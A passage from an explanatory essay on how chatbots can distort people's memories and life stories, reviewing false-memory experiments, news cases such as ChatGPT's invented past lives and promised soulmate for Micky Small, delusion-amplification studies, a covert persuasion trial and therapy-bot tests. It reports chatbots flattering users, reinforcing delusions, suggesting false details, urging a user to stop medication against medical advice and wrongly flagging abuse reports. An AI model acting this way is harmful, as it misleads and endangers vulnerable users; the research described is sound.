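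Age, gender and education made no significant difference to how many false details people reported. People who were less familiar with chatbots had more false memories, and so did people who were more familiar with AI in general. These two kinds of experience probably overlap, so their opposite effects are hard to interpret.

### False details slipped into a conversation

In a second experiment from the same laboratory, the chatbot discussed an article instead of questioning a witness. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes how 180 people read an article and were divided into five groups. One group did nothing further. One read an honest summary of the article, and another read a misleading summary. The fourth group discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and the fifth with a misleading one.

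Hedrih (2026) gives more details in a PsyPost news report, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. Each group had 36 people, and the LLM was GPT-4o. The misleading versions mixed false claims with true ones. Participants then answered 15 questions, each asking whether a point had appeared in the original article. Ten had, and five were false.

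People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. The paper's abstract states that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. The honest chatbot did not have the same effect as the misleading one, so discussing the article without being given false claims was not enough to distort people's memory of it. A conversation may take longer than reading a summary and repeat a claim more often, which could partly explain why the misleading chatbot had a larger effect than the misleading summary.

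The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their accurate memories than the honest versions did. In the robbery experiment, confidence in true memories had not changed. The results may differ because the robbery chatbot confirmed people's correct answers, whereas a reader who notices that the chatbot's version differs from their own has to decide which to trust. People who come to distrust their own memory may be easier to persuade of something else.

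Participants answered immediately after the conversation and had to remember where they had read something. A person who had seen a false claim about shoplifting in the chat could easily think it came from the article. This is a memory error, but a much smaller error than remembering an event that never happened.

MIT Media Lab presents these two experiments and a third, on AI-edited images, as evidence of an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". None of the three compared the AI with a person who was trying to mislead, so they aren't evidence that the capacity is unprecedented.

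### Witnesses who asked GPT-4 for help

An experiment presented at a human-computer interaction conference comes closer to how people normally use chatbots. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of an apparent robbery in a convenience store. A person in a helmet enters, people fall to the floor, a yellow liquid spills and a bottle rolls away. No weapon is clearly visible, and it is hard to tell what is happening.

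After 15 minutes, participants wrote a witness statement, using GPT-4 however they liked. Thirteen used the model without special instructions. The other 15 used a version with instructions based on a guide for interviewing eyewitnesses. For instance, if a witness mentioned a vehicle, the model was supposed to ask what colour it was, not whether it was red. An hour later, everyone took a test of 50 factual questions, rated their opinions of the incident and gave an interview.

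The two groups scored almost the same on the memory test, averaging 24.23 correct answers with the ordinary model and 24.20 with the guided one. Individual scores varied enough that the result is compatible with a true difference of about three points in either direction. No group wrote without GPT-4, so the study cannot show whether either version helped or harmed memory.

The groups did differ in how they judged the robber. On a scale from 3 to 21, where higher scores were more favourable, users of the ordinary model gave an average of 8.15 and users of the guided model 10.00. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unguided chatbot may amplify bias. But they compared four kinds of opinion, and only this one differed significantly. If the models had no effect, at least one difference this large would turn up by chance about 16% of the time, assuming the four opinions were unrelated.

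Among users of the guided model, those who thought they had understood the incident clearly tended to score higher on the factual test. Among users of the ordinary model, those who thought so tended instead to have a higher opinion of GPT-4's accuracy and a lower opinion of the robber. Correlations vary a lot in groups of 13 and 15, and finding one in the first group but not in the second does not establish that the groups differ. It would be worrying if they did, because an ordinary chatbot might then be making people's sense of clarity a worse guide to what they remember.

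### What the ordinary model did

The interviews are more informative than the test. Some participants submitted statements written entirely by GPT-4, and others wrote their own and asked it only to correct the language. One asked it for general tips on recalling an event and then wrote alone. Another saw no point in asking about the robbery, since GPT-4 had not watched the video.

Several users of the ordinary model asked it to help them remember. After one described what he could recall, GPT-4 asked, "Was there an accomplice acting as a lookout for the intruder?" This is a poor question by the standards of child interviewing because it introduces a person the witness had not mentioned. Nobody had told GPT-4 to mislead him, and he appreciated the question because it pointed out something he had overlooked.

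GPT-4 also added details to the statements. Participants noticed the obvious mistakes, such as sounds in a silent video. They were much less sure about plausible details, such as the number of people or the colour of their clothes, and tended to blame their own memory when they could not tell whether GPT-4 was right. One participant found the text similar to what they had thought and suspected that some details had been added, but "just didn't know how to correct it". Fluent writing may make this worse, because a statement without gaps doesn't show where the witness was unsure.

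Another participant said that GPT-4 "will convince you of the direction you're going", even if that direction is wrong. In that case, the witness would supply the mistake and the chatbot would develop it, whereas in the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, the researchers had chosen the false details in advance.

The guided version avoided some of these problems. A participant compared their original memory to the body of a tree and GPT-4's questions to its branches, and liked that GPT-4 did not ask about things that weren't there. But even careful questions can seem to confirm an answer. One user of the guided version assumed they were right because "it didn't say I was wrong after I said it". Brewin and Andrews had the same worry about therapists who offer only support.

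These are a few people's reports of their own experience, and Zhou and colleagues did not count how often GPT-4 introduced a detail or how often a false detail reached the final statement. Some participant numbers attached to the quotations do not match the groups, so it is not always clear which version a speaker used. Still, the interviews show that an ordinary chatbot can suggest things to a witness who has asked only for help.

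### A chatbot that helped witnesses remember

A chatbot can also improve a witness's memory. Dando and Adam (2025) tested one, ChatCharlie, on 90 mock witnesses in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*. Ten minutes after the event, a third of the witnesses gave a brief account to a person and a third gave one to ChatCharlie. The person and the chatbot both followed a police protocol from England and Wales, which consists of a few simple questions. The remaining third gave no account. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

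| First account | Correct details after a week | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 85.2% |

People who had given an early account remembered more, and the chatbot did about as well as the human interviewer. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups. The benefit came from recalling the event soon after it happened, which strengthens memory.

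ChatCharlie's success suggests that the use of a chatbot alone doesn't explain the results of Chan and colleagues. In both experiments, witnesses typed their answers to a chatbot shortly after an event. But ChatCharlie collected what they remembered, while the MIT chatbot told them what they should have seen. The experiment with the articles had a similar contrast, between honest and misleading chatbots that used the same LLM.

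### From a robbery to a childhood

All these witnesses tried to remember something they had seen once, no more than a week earlier, that had nothing to do with their own lives. A person who talks to a companion chatbot about her father knew him for years and has many memories to compare with anything the chatbot suggests. Those memories may protect her, just as students' pleasant memories of cookies seem to have protected them from a false suggestion. Most users also know that a chatbot has no footage of their childhood, whereas participants in the robbery experiment had reason to think that a police chatbot had access to evidence.

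Other differences make her more vulnerable. Her memories are decades old, and she may badly want an explanation. The robbery conversations lasted 10 to 20 minutes, while conversations with a companion can go on for months. The researchers could check every answer against the video, but nobody can do that for a dinner-table conversation in 1985. Much of what matters to her is a judgement, such as whether her father was cruel, rather than a detail like a tattoo.

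No published experiment seems to have tested whether a conversation with an LLM can give people a false memory of their own past. The third MIT experiment, *Synthetic Human Memories*, included wedding photographs and other personal pictures, but none showed the participants' own lives. In that experiment, AI-generated videos made from edited images led to about twice as many false memories as the unedited images.

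In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 Australians to use generative AI to edit their own photos from about one, five and ten years ago. One prompt invited them to make a photo better match their memory. Participants cared more about whether a picture felt right than about whether it was accurate. They readily changed the surroundings but did not want to alter a person's identity. Wu and colleagues warn that editing could shift what people remember, but their study, a single session of about 90 minutes, did not test this. Because participants chose the changes themselves, the study is better evidence of what people want from such a tool than of what a tool can make them believe.

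Developers of reminiscence chatbots have mostly not measured whether the memories people recount are accurate. In *GuideLLM* (2025), an LLM interviewed people for their autobiographies. The questionnaire asked which of two chatbots was more comforting and which was better at identifying past memories, but did not ask about the accuracy of those memories. A chatbot that encouraged people to invent childhood memories could do well on such questions.

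*Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides couples and other loved ones through memories they share. Some participants emphasised the pleasant parts because a third party was listening. One mentioned difficulties on a trip and said, "I don't want to share those with a third party". If William James was right that people come to remember the version they tell, a chatbot could influence memories by being present while people tell them. These participants at least talked with someone else who had been there and could object, whereas people who use companion chatbots normally talk to them alone.

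People can also lose track of which thoughts were their own. In the experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people developed ideas and wrote text with or without AI, and later had to remember which parts came from the AI. They remembered less accurately if they had used AI at all, and least accurately when they and the AI had each done part of the work. Conversations with a chatbot about one's past are usually mixed in this way. The user describes an event, the chatbot suggests a reason for it, and the user puts that reason into her own words. If she later forgets that the chatbot suggested it, she may think she has always known it about herself.

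An implantation study with a chatbot could test this. Researchers could ask relatives about a minor childhood event, then have participants discuss it with a chatbot that uses open prompts, offers an interpretation, or agrees with whatever they suspect. The researchers would need to measure separately whether participants believe the event happened, whether they remember it, and what they think it means. They would also need to check again after several weeks whether participants still know which ideas came from the chatbot.

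## People whose life stories changed in conversation with chatbots

Until someone runs such an experiment, most of the evidence about chatbots and people's pasts comes from users who told journalists their stories and relatives who watched them change. Few of these stories involve memories. More often the user came to believe something about a past they did not remember, gave real events a new meaning, or developed a delusion, a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it.

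A person can develop a delusion without changing their life story. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had built a mathematical framework in a single week that could change the world. He was wrong about what he had achieved, but he did not change his account of his childhood. News reports often call such episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a medical term and lumps together people with very different problems.

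### A babysitter and a drowning

The case closest to recovered memory therapy also has some of the weakest evidence. In May 2025 a woman identified as Kat told Rolling Stone that her former husband credited AI with recovering a memory of a babysitter trying to drown him.

Miles Klee, who reported the story, described the marriage in the KQED podcast *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*. Kat and her husband had both been married before and had agreed to base this marriage on facts and reason. He started using a chatbot around 2023, first to write messages to her and then to ask it philosophical questions. Within weeks she hardly recognised him. He told her he had survived several near-death experiences and could save the universe. At their last meeting he made her turn off her phone because he feared someone was spying on him. She then broke off contact.

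The magazine's account of the memory comes from Kat, who heard about it from her husband. Without a transcript of the conversation, nobody can tell whether the chatbot suggested the babysitter, asked an open question, or responded to something he had always half remembered. The event may have happened. But the memory fit his new view of himself very well, because he thought he had survived several brushes with death for a purpose and this added another. That is a reason to doubt the memory, but it doesn't show where the memory came from.

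### Micky Small's past lives

The evidence is much better for Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, because she gave journalists her chat logs. She had used ChatGPT for her writing almost daily for about a year and a half when the conversations changed in the spring of 2025. ChatGPT told her that she had been an Egyptian priestess and a French cabaret singer, that she and her soulmate had run a feminist bookstore in 1949, and that they had shared 87 earlier lives.

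It also promised that she would meet this woman in her present life, Bond (2026) reported for NPR in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*. ChatGPT set the meeting for 27 April, just before sunset, by a bench on coastal bluffs. Small went to look at the place beforehand and found no bench, so ChatGPT moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. Nobody came. ChatGPT briefly dropped its persona, which it called Solara, and apologised for leading her to expect something in real life. Then it became Solara again and said the soulmate had not been ready. Four weeks later Small waited in a Los Angeles bookstore at 3:14 p.m., the time ChatGPT had given her. When nobody came there either, she stopped believing.

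Small does not describe remembering the cabaret or the bookstore in either interview. She had acquired false beliefs about the past and a false belief about the future. She already believed in past lives, as many people do without being ill, and ChatGPT supplied the details. The promised meetings made her story unusually easy to test, but she kept believing it after the first meeting didn't happen, because ChatGPT explained this away, much as the therapist had explained away the lawsuit that Joseph de Rivera's interviewee had read about.

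It is less clear whether Small or ChatGPT introduced the idea of past lives. Small insists that she never asked for role-play or for past lives. She told NPR that during her ordinary writing, ChatGPT said it had been with her "through lifetimes". She told CBS News that she had asked how long they had been working on stories together. ChatGPT answered that it had been a year and a half, but that it thought they had been "building worlds" for much longer, and she wanted to know more. Both remarks may come from the same conversation. But if the "building worlds" remark came first, it was vague enough to be a figure of speech, and Small's own beliefs may have led her to read past lives into it. The two reports also give different ages for her in the story, 42,000 years in one and at least 12,000 in the other, though ChatGPT may well have given her both figures.

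Small often asked whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT insisted that the soulmate existed and "brushes her teeth like anyone else". Simple flattery does not explain this, because a chatbot that agreed with everything would have accepted her doubts. Small told NPR that the more ChatGPT emphasised something, the more she felt it could be true. She has since concluded that the chatbot reflected and expanded on what she wanted to hear.

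### Chad Nicholls and what ChatGPT stored

Chad Nicholls, a 50-year-old from Ohio with a background in coding, asked ChatGPT for parenting advice in the spring of 2025, and the conversation moved on to his own childhood. He had grown up in an abusive religious community that he calls a cult, and had left it as a young adult. He said ChatGPT's replies took on a motherly tone. "I thought I was healing myself for the first time ever", he told CBS News.

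After hours of this, ChatGPT told him that he was teaching it empathy by sharing his experience, and that he had discovered a new method of training AI. He spent six months and a lot of money building a free chatbot to help other people with their trauma. He often worked until two in the morning, got up at six, and withdrew from his family. Then he saw a television report about Allan Brooks and recognised his own story, much as JK had recognised his treatment in a newspaper article.

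Nicholls does not seem to have acquired any false memories, and nobody disputes his account of his upbringing. His discovery was a delusion, or close to one. Whether he was healing is open to interpretation and may have changed over the six months, since talking about his childhood could have helped him before the rest harmed him. The evidence is his own testimony to two news outlets, neither of which quotes his logs at length.

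Nicholls puts much of the blame on ChatGPT's long-term memory. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI enabled the chatbot to draw on all of a user's past conversations. Harrison Dupré reports in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* that as Nicholls used the chatbot more, it adopted a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. He said he had given it "so much context to grab from".

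The same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning a summer trip. He told the Wall Street Journal that for months afterwards it steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage. This irritated him, and he told ChatGPT so. Someone less sure of himself might have concluded that the divorce explained more of his life than he had realised.

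Users mostly do not choose what the chatbot stores. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that users had requested fewer than 5% of the 7,051 updates it examined to ChatGPT's memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that 52% of the memories in another collection contained psychological information about the user, and that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had provided.

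Even an accurate record can mislead when a chatbot draws on it later. Suppose a woman types, on a bad evening, that her father never loved her. The chatbot could correctly note that she felt this way that evening. But if it noted that her father did not love her, it would turn the feeling into a fact, and any later conversation about her marriage or work could start from it. Dr X's sessions with Sara built on one another in the same way. The philosopher Lucy Osler told the Wall Street Journal that personalised chatbots "can box you in" and could confirm the stories people tell about themselves and make them sound more real.

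Stored records can also help people let go of a story about themselves. In her chapter on self-knowledge, Osler discusses the philosopher Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records can support people during depression. A mood diary, for example, could remind someone that earlier low periods had passed. But Osler adds that years of depressed entries might make it harder for someone to start thinking of herself as happy. Whether a chatbot's records help or hinder probably depends on what it brings up and when.

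It is unclear whether the memory upgrade set off the crises of that spring. Small believes it did, for herself and many others. Two men whose wives had come to believe in a spiritual world inside ChatGPT compared their experiences and found that both marriages had begun to break down after the upgrade. But late that month OpenAI also released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew. Small's trouble seems to have started in early April, too early for the flattering version to have caused it and possibly too early for the memory upgrade.

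Courts may eventually have better evidence, because jurors should be able to read what the chatbot wrote if a case goes to trial. Harrison Dupré counts more than 20 individual lawsuits over psychological harm, physical harm or deaths that the plaintiffs connect with ChatGPT. In one, the family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado who died by suicide, argues that the chatbot's memory created "deeper intimacy". In their last conversation, according to the chat logs, the chatbot referred to what he had told it about his childhood while it helped him romanticise death. If the family is right, ChatGPT gave a new and dangerous meaning to real memories rather than creating false ones. OpenAI has defended its safety work, retired GPT-4o and said that its newer models flatter users less.

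### Cases from hospitals

Doctors have published a few cases in which they or the family could read the conversations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who was confused when her parents took her to an emergency department. She had not slept for a week, believed she had great powers, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

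Ancestors appeared in both her chats and her hallucinations, so the conversations probably contributed to what she believed. But the conversations may not have made her ill. She also had cold symptoms, a slight fever and a racing heart, and her doctors investigated possible physical causes at length.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who turned to a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot discussed his symptoms with him extensively and presented them as signs of progress in a spiritual awakening, an idea that became a large part of his delusions. His doctors attributed the psychosis itself to a drug. The report includes parts of the conversation, so there is good evidence of what the chatbot told him, but much less evidence of how he would have fared without it.

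### Teenagers and their characters

Many people who use companion chatbots act out stories with them, which gives them a second set of events to remember. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers, about relationships with chatbots. One poster sometimes remembered an event but could not tell whether it had happened in real life or in a chat.

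Namvarpour and colleagues infer that some chats had entered users' autobiographical memory alongside experiences with other people, but the one post they quote about this is weak evidence. Users could plausibly confuse the two, since people who write with AI soon forget which ideas were their own. But the user who wrote the post had noticed the problem and was unsure, while someone with a full false memory would have felt sure that the event took place.

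Several other writers thought that role-play had changed their personality or how they saw it. One noticed that the characters they often played were affecting their behaviour. Another was unintentionally starting to resemble those characters more than felt comfortable. Such changes can also be welcome. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and realised that their assigned gender did not fit. Unlike the writer who was starting to resemble their characters, this user had chosen the experiment and judged the result.

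The researchers did not know the writers' ages, so an LLM judged from each post whether its writer was probably between 13 and 17. It was right in about 91% of 1,000 test cases. The researchers also searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so these problems are more common in the collection than in ordinary use. The posts can show that a teenager has described an experience, but not how many teenagers have had it.

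### How common this is

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate includes everyone with such signs, whatever the cause, and many of them would have been ill without a chatbot.

Other counts have no denominator. The Human Line Project, an organisation for people who have been through AI-related delusions, runs support groups with over 300 members, including Small, Nicholls and Brooks. Its founder has heard from more than 400 people. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) mentions an analysis of 43 cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press reports, advises caution in interpreting such stories because they contain journalists' and relatives'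 impressions, not validated measurements.

All these figures concern crises. They would not include a woman who has come to believe, over a year of chats, that her mother never cared for her. She would not think anything had gone wrong, and she might be right.

### Deference and control

Osler offers two opposite explanations of how a chatbot can distort someone's life story. The first is narrative deference, the philosopher Eleanor Byrne's term for letting someone else have authority over a central part of one's own life story. A person might do this after an illness that left gaps in her memory. Osler thinks a chatbot cannot fill such gaps, because it did not witness the events. But she expects users to defer to its interpretations, since they experience it as a kind of person and also trust it as an impartial machine.

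She may underestimate how far people will defer to a narrator who wasn't there, as long as the narrator seems to have some special way of knowing. Isabella hadn't been there, and neither had the computer that seemed to know about childhood illnesses from strawberry ice cream. Small likewise let ChatGPT tell her about 1949.

Studies in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggest one reason why people defer to chatbots. Participants debated everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something whose position they took to be fixed. People may behave differently when the subject is their own life, and Small argued repeatedly.

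Osler's second explanation is that the user has too much control. Her example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II and was arrested there. Chail, who was later diagnosed with psychosis, believed he was a trained assassin. When he told this to his companion on the app Replika, which he called his girlfriend, it confirmed his story and reassured him about his abilities.

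The two problems need different remedies. A chatbot that never introduced new content could not have added the bookstore to Small's story, but it could still have praised Chail. Many cases will involve both problems, as Small's probably did.

### Mutual belief amplification

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological folie à deux* how a user who steers a conversation with a chatbot can come to defer to it. The title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which has learned from people's ratings to agree, treats it as reasonable. The user takes this as an outside opinion and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply builds on that statement, so it is firmer too, and the user ends up deferring to an exaggerated version of her own idea.

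Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations about a worrying incident at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to openly encouraging of paranoia. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. No human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia, so the result shows only that this can happen between two programs. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative. They expect the greatest risk among people who are isolated or already ill, and milder effects in everyone else.

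Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in real conversations. Nineteen people, many of them from the Human Line Project, donated logs with 390,447 messages. A program marked the messages that endorsed a delusion, which came to 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots'. The researchers then modelled the probability $p$ that a speaker's next message would do so:

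$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{other}}\,z_{\text{other}} + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speaker's usual tendency. Each $z$ adds up the earlier delusional messages from the other party or from the speaker, and a message counts for less with every turn that passes. Each $\beta$ measures how strongly that total affects the next message. The model gave these estimates:

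| Whose earlier messages | Whose next message | Strength ($\beta$) | Turns until the effect halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's | Chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot's | User's | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot's | Chatbot's | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User's | User's | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A delusional message from the user very strongly affects the chatbot's reply, but the effect soon fades. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer, and after about two turns it is the stronger of the two. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasts longest and was, on average, the largest of all, so a chatbot that has accepted an idea tends to continue with it.

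A model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the logs much worse. This supports the loop but does not prove it, because a chatbot's message can predict the user's next one without causing it, for instance by putting into words what the user was about to type anyway. Human raters also disagreed with the program on a third of the user messages it had marked as delusional. And all 19 people had been through delusional episodes, many of them about conscious chatbots or new scientific theories. Nobody has fitted such a model to ordinary conversations, such as those about a difficult father.

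### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives a less alarming picture of what a chatbot can do to ordinary users. The researchers built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

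| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to argue about basic income. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered it, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This explains only part of the weak result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did get at least one covert argument. People whose usual conversations offered more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks about basic income, such as in a chat about household bills, seem to have very little effect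 even when they are repeated.

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot about her unhappiness raises the subject herself, stays with it, and asks for an explanation, so her conversations resemble the open persuasion more than the covert kind. A chatbot that develops a user's own suspicion also meets little resistance, whereas the covert chatbot had to argue against what people already thought. She also can't look up the answer, and she can't easily ask someone who knows it unless she is willing to take the question to her family.

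There are also reasons to expect smaller effects. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas most people have firm views about their parents. They also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward. In a separate test on the same service, a chatbot presented a positive view of social media, and the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks. A companion chatbot could renew a fading effect by talking with the user every evening, but no experiment has tested that.

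A few people can also change a lot without much effect on the average. If OpenAI's figure of 0.07% applied to the participants in this experiment, about two of the 3,160 would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Even if the chatbot had affected both of them as badly as ChatGPT affected Small, the average would hardly have changed.

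## Therapy bots: how they behave in tests and what rules bind them

A therapy bot has constant chances to influence its users, whereas the chatbot that argued covertly about basic income seldom had one. People come to a therapy bot to discuss why they feel as they do, and any reply that agrees, advises or explains can affect what they conclude. Researchers have tested LLMs in this role, mostly by telling a general-purpose model to act as a counsellor. They looked mainly for dangerous replies, but some of their tests are also relevant to suggestion.

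### "Tell me more"

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) first reviewed ten guidelines and manuals to find out what good therapists do. Then they wrote ten messages that a client might send, two for each of five kinds of symptom, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. They chose messages to which a bad reply would be easy to recognise. For example, if a client who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges, a list of bridges counted as a failure.

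Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, even with instructions that summarised the guidelines. Five publicly available therapy bots replied appropriately only about 50% of the time, though each answered just ten messages.

The LLMs did worst with delusions. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to delusional messages about 45% of the time. In one message, the client claimed to be dead and wondered why everyone was behaving normally. None of the LLMs replied that the client was alive, but all asked to hear more. Noni, a bot on the support platform 7 Cups, answered that the client seemed to have difficult feelings "after passing away".

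"Tell me more" is an open prompt and adds no details, but here it left a false belief in place as the starting point for the rest of the conversation.

A chatbot can safely tell someone who is typing that they are alive, but it has much less basis for judging whether a client's father abused her. If it learned to contradict every unlikely belief, it would dismiss some true memories. Moore and colleagues left out post-traumatic stress disorder because there are many right ways to respond to it, so we can learn little from their test about how LLMs handle reports of past abuse.

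In another experiment, Moore and colleagues described people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence and asked questions from an American survey, such as whether the LLM would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Neither did so when the person had only everyday worries. Moore and colleagues accept that such answers may not predict how an LLM would treat a client. Still, the LLMs were drawing conclusions about a person from a diagnosis, as Marche Isabella did.

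### Advice before questions

Most therapy sessions do not involve a crisis, and *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied these more ordinary ones. For 18 months, the researchers followed seven peer counsellors who were trying to turn LLMs into competent counsellors. The peer counsellors wrote instructions based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which clients learn to examine unhelpful thoughts, and tested them in 110 sessions with themselves as clients. The researchers also had an LLM write its own replies to clients' messages from real text sessions with human counsellors. Three psychologists judged 27 of these simulated sessions.

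The study lists 15 kinds of ethical violation, several of which resemble the errors of the recovered memory therapists. The LLMs "imposed solutions without asking for additional context", as one psychologist put it, and their replies were so long that a session felt like a lecture. They also kept classifying very different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. This explanation is much less dangerous than hidden abuse, but a counsellor who applies it to everyone makes the same mistake of choosing an explanation before hearing the client.

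In one simulated session, a client felt that she was a burden and that her father's behaviour showed he wished she had never been born. The LLM replied that she had shared "a very significant pain", the feeling that her father might wish this. The psychologists thought the reply reinforced an unhealthy belief, and one described the client as out of touch.

The psychologists may have been right about the client, but the printed exchange does not establish it. They could not know what her father wished, and some parents do resent their children. The LLM called her belief a feeling and added the word "might", which is close to what Carl Rogers would have done. A neutral therapist could ask what her father had done to make her believe this. The LLM did not ask in the part of the session that Iftikhar and colleagues published.

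One peer counsellor noticed that the system often flagged messages about female perpetrators of abuse as violations of its terms, but let similar messages about men through. If this happened regularly, a user describing abuse by her mother would have received a warning instead of a reply.

Iftikhar and colleagues did not count how often each violation occurred or review human counsellors in the same way. The clients in the simulated sessions were responding to a human, so the researchers could not see how they would have reacted to the LLM. The models tested included GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, all now old.

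Experts still make similar complaints. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), experts judged how LLMs respond to a rupture, a breakdown in the relationship between therapist and client. They said the LLMs acknowledged the problem but moved on to solutions too quickly, and assumed how the client felt instead of asking. One expert objected that a reply "just kind of assumes that this person's in a lot of pain". Another loved the replies that pointed out patterns in the client's experiences, which is also a kind of interpretation, but she wanted the LLMs to spend more time on what the client felt first.

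### A user who blamed the medication

*No license required* (2026), by Hengesbach and Winters, describes how therapy chatbots responded to a user who already had a theory about their problem. Hengesbach and Winters work for two American consumer organisations, U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. One researcher exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular therapist or psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to. The researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who thought that their antidepressant was not helping and that their psychiatrist was wrong.

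The characters were cautious at first. When the user first suggested stopping the drug, in the 48th message, a character called Therapist 1 in the report asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. Fifteen messages later, it was praising the user's bravery. It eventually gave the user a schedule for reducing the dose. When the user mentioned that the psychiatrist considered the drug helpful, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character resisted for longer but eventually supported the plan to stop as well.

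Therapist 1 also changed the user's account of their past. The user had said only, "i liked myself better when I wasn't on the meds". The character answered that the user had felt awake and alive then and was now "flattened out by chemical intervention".

The psychiatrist character did the opposite. It began with a good open question about what life had been like before the medication, but immediately offered two answers: "Were you truly better… or just quieter in your pain?" It added that people sometimes romanticise the past.

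Both characters described a period of the user's life they knew almost nothing about, though neither invented an event. A real user could have come away remembering that period as a time of feeling alive or as a time of hidden suffering, depending on which character they chose.

In this small test, one person held one conversation with each of the five characters, working from a list of complaints. Three of the characters did not provide a plan for stopping the drug. The test shows that such conversations can happen, but not how common they are.

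Tests of single replies can miss failures that develop over a long conversation. According to Hengesbach and Winters, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) presents a Chinese test designed for longer conversations. The test uses specific boundaries drawn from provisions of China's Mental Health Law and four professional documents, and checks whether a model stays within them as a conversation develops.

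### How often LLMs interpret

Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, measured what newer LLMs do at each turn of a therapy session. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a health technology company. Together with psychologists, they defined ten "moves" a therapist can make. These include asking for information, reflecting what the client has said without adding a new explanation, and interpreting, which means offering the therapist's own hypothesis about a meaning, cause or pattern. Their example of an interpretation is "I wonder if withdrawing protects you from the rejection you expect."

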